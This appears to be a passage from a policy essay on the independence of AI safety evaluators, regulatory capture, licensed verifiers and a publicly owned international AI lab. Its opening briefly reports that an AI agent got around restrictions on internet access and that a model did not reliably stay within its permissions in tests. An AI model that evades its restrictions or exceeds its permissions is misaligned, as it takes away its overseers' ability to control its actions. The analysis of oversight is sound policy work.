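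OpenAI's conduct in September seems to point the other way. It paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

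This shows that internal tests can stop a valuable release, and it suggests that the testers didn't hide what they found. But by then OpenAI was under intense scrutiny over the Hugging Face attack. In terms of the three-tier model, management had little to gain from concealing another problem because another incident would have been so damaging. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what the testers could achieve under less scrutiny. Management may also have agreed with them. The Safety and Security Committee refusing a release that Altman still wanted would be better evidence of independence.

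In the third episode, METR, an outside evaluator, examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed its staff over about 11 weeks to find out how much AI was speeding up the development of new AI. This work was separate from the embedded programme. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models had been low. But it thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, and it judged that the public version of the Risk Report understated the acceleration. METR published the review on 5 November, the month Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public for the first time.

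An evaluator under Anthropic's influence would probably have chosen gentler wording or a later date. But few people can check METR's work, which is the harder problem. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster.

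That reason may be sincere, and a redaction made openly under an agreed rule is not capture. But readers had to take METR's conclusion on trust, while METR had seen the evidence and said much of it had several plausible interpretations. The company and METR itself were the most able to challenge that conclusion.

The last episode is OpenAI's dismissals in October. If Balesni and Korbak are right, management tried to limit what evaluators could learn, much as the US Energy Department did with its nuclear safety board. That would be evidence of intent, but it would not show that any evaluator had softened a finding, and OpenAI's embedded evaluators had not yet started work.

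### A hundred news articles

Some researchers think the evidence of capture across AI policy is already overwhelming. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) call on policymakers to treat it as an emergency. They list 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories. These mechanisms include lobbying, the revolving door, funding research and exaggerating what a technology can do. They counted 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles.

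The researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from a collection they had built up while discussing capture. For the other 75, they selected Reuters stories from three periods around international AI summits, using headline words such as "regulat", "openai" and "summit". They found at least one mechanism in 64 of those 75 stories.

The researchers chose the first set of articles for being about capture, so it is weak evidence of how common each mechanism is. Lobbying appears in 40% of the first set and 3% of the Reuters stories, and the revolving door in 24% and 5%, respectively. The Reuters set is better evidence, but it comes from one news agency in months when governments and AI companies were constantly meeting. Neither set is compared with coverage of other industries, where reporters might describe just as much lobbying.

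Two people read each article separately. They marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles, at least one of the same mechanisms in another 44, and none of the same mechanisms in 35. They then discussed their differences, resolved what they could, and dropped claims on which they could not agree. This is a reasonable way to reach a final list, but the low initial agreement suggests that another team would have produced a different one.

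The biggest difficulty is what counts as a mechanism. The list includes complaining about unfair rules and breaking copyright or privacy law, although a company can break a law without influencing anyone who enforces it. Birhane and colleagues say that their study is descriptive and does not measure how much capture occurs. The total of 249 shows that reporters often describe companies using methods that could lead to capture. Carpenter and Moss require evidence that such methods moved policy away from the public interest, which the total does not provide.

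A few of their examples deserve closer investigation. One is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies helped draft and in which protections for human rights ended up optional. An investigator could compare successive drafts with the companies' comments. Another is Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became an adviser to and shareholder in Mistral, a French AI company. France is a founder of the European Future AI Initiative, so a lab of that kind could face the same overlap between a government and its national AI company.

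### Should developers choose their own verifiers?

Freedman and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, want licensed private organisations to check AI companies. In the system Hadfield calls "regulatory markets", the government would set safety outcomes and license competing verifiers to certify that developers meet them. Dean Ball, a policy writer, has proposed a version he calls "private governance". Supporters argue that officials understand AI less well than the companies do and that fixed rules soon become outdated. They say private verifiers could hire better experts and would have to compete on quality.

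Freedman and Hadfield add that the public knows about the summer's break-ins only because the companies chose to disclose them. They support the FRONTIER Act, a US House bill that would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that has turned Ball's idea into model legislation, so he is an advocate as well as an analyst.

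*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers. Connecticut has passed a law for a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court. A California bill, SB 813, proposed protecting companies from some lawsuits if they met an accredited organisation's standards.

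The choice of verifier can bias the result even if all the verifiers are honest. Suppose 80% of competent experts who saw the evidence about dangerous biology would recommend a three-month delay. If five verifiers judge the evidence independently, the chance that at least one would approve the release on schedule is about 67%. With ten verifiers, it is 89%. Real verifiers would share methods and agree more often than this, and a developer could not consult all of them about every model. But after a few releases it would know which one tended to approve releases, and competition would then reward the most lenient verifier instead of the best.

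Supporters answer that the government can withdraw a verifier's licence. This works when failures are frequent enough to show who is lax, but it works badly for a disaster that might happen once in decades, since a careless verifier could keep a clean record for years. It would be better for the government to assign verifiers by lot and pay them from a levy on developers. Licensing doesn't require developers to choose their verifiers, and this arrangement would keep the private expertise that Hadfield and Ball value.

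The essay proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged a risk. But an insurer can lose only what it has promised to pay. In the earlier example, a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster gave the public an expected loss of €10 billion. If the policy covered €10 billion, the insurer's expected loss would be only €10 million, so it would have far too little reason to insist on a delay. Freedman and Hadfield also point out that insurers have no trusted outside assessments to base prices on, so insurance would need verifiers too. If the insurer hired the verifiers, at least the developer would not be their client.

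In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a third design, a standards body for advanced AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American brokerage firms fund and the SEC supervises. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare this to credit ratings, for which the companies being rated also pay. They write that requiring more public members than industry members on the board helps, but that the public members may develop conflicts of interest of their own.

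The proposal would let industry money pay for shared testing equipment but not for the rules that define "safe" and "tested". Companies would also have to commit funding and access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw one or the other. These are sensible protections, and the first exposes a weakness in the European plan for a jointly owned lab, in which management would help write the safety framework. The proposal includes no evidence that separating industry money from rule-writing has worked elsewhere. The separation would also need neutral funding, which the United States does not yet have for this purpose.

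### What public ownership would change

A jointly owned lab could fund evaluators from its founding budget. The member states could pay them for a fixed term, choose them by lot and give them a right of access that the director could not withdraw. No private company has offered evaluators all three protections.

The lab would also have fewer commercial secrets to keep from its owners. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR partly because METR's evaluators may work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Permanent staff of a safety body would not raise this concern, though reviewers borrowed from national institutes might. McCandlish's other argument, that details could help competitors go faster, would apply fully to a lab racing an outside rival. Governments could also classify the evidence, and classification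 would be harder to challenge than a company's redaction.

Anthropic changed its policy on its own in February. The member states could prevent an international lab from doing the same by putting the main rules in the founding agreement, but they might leave the details in a framework they could revise by vote. If the lab lost its lead, they would hear the same argument that persuaded Anthropic.

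Public ownership could remove some checks that private companies face. California sued OpenAI in November, citing 80 incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a loss of control, and the US Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies. A jointly owned lab would probably have the usual immunity of international organisations. Unless its founding agreement waived that immunity, no attorney general could bring such a case, and a tester dismissed after talking to an outside evaluator might have to appeal to a tribunal set up by the member states instead of suing in a national court.
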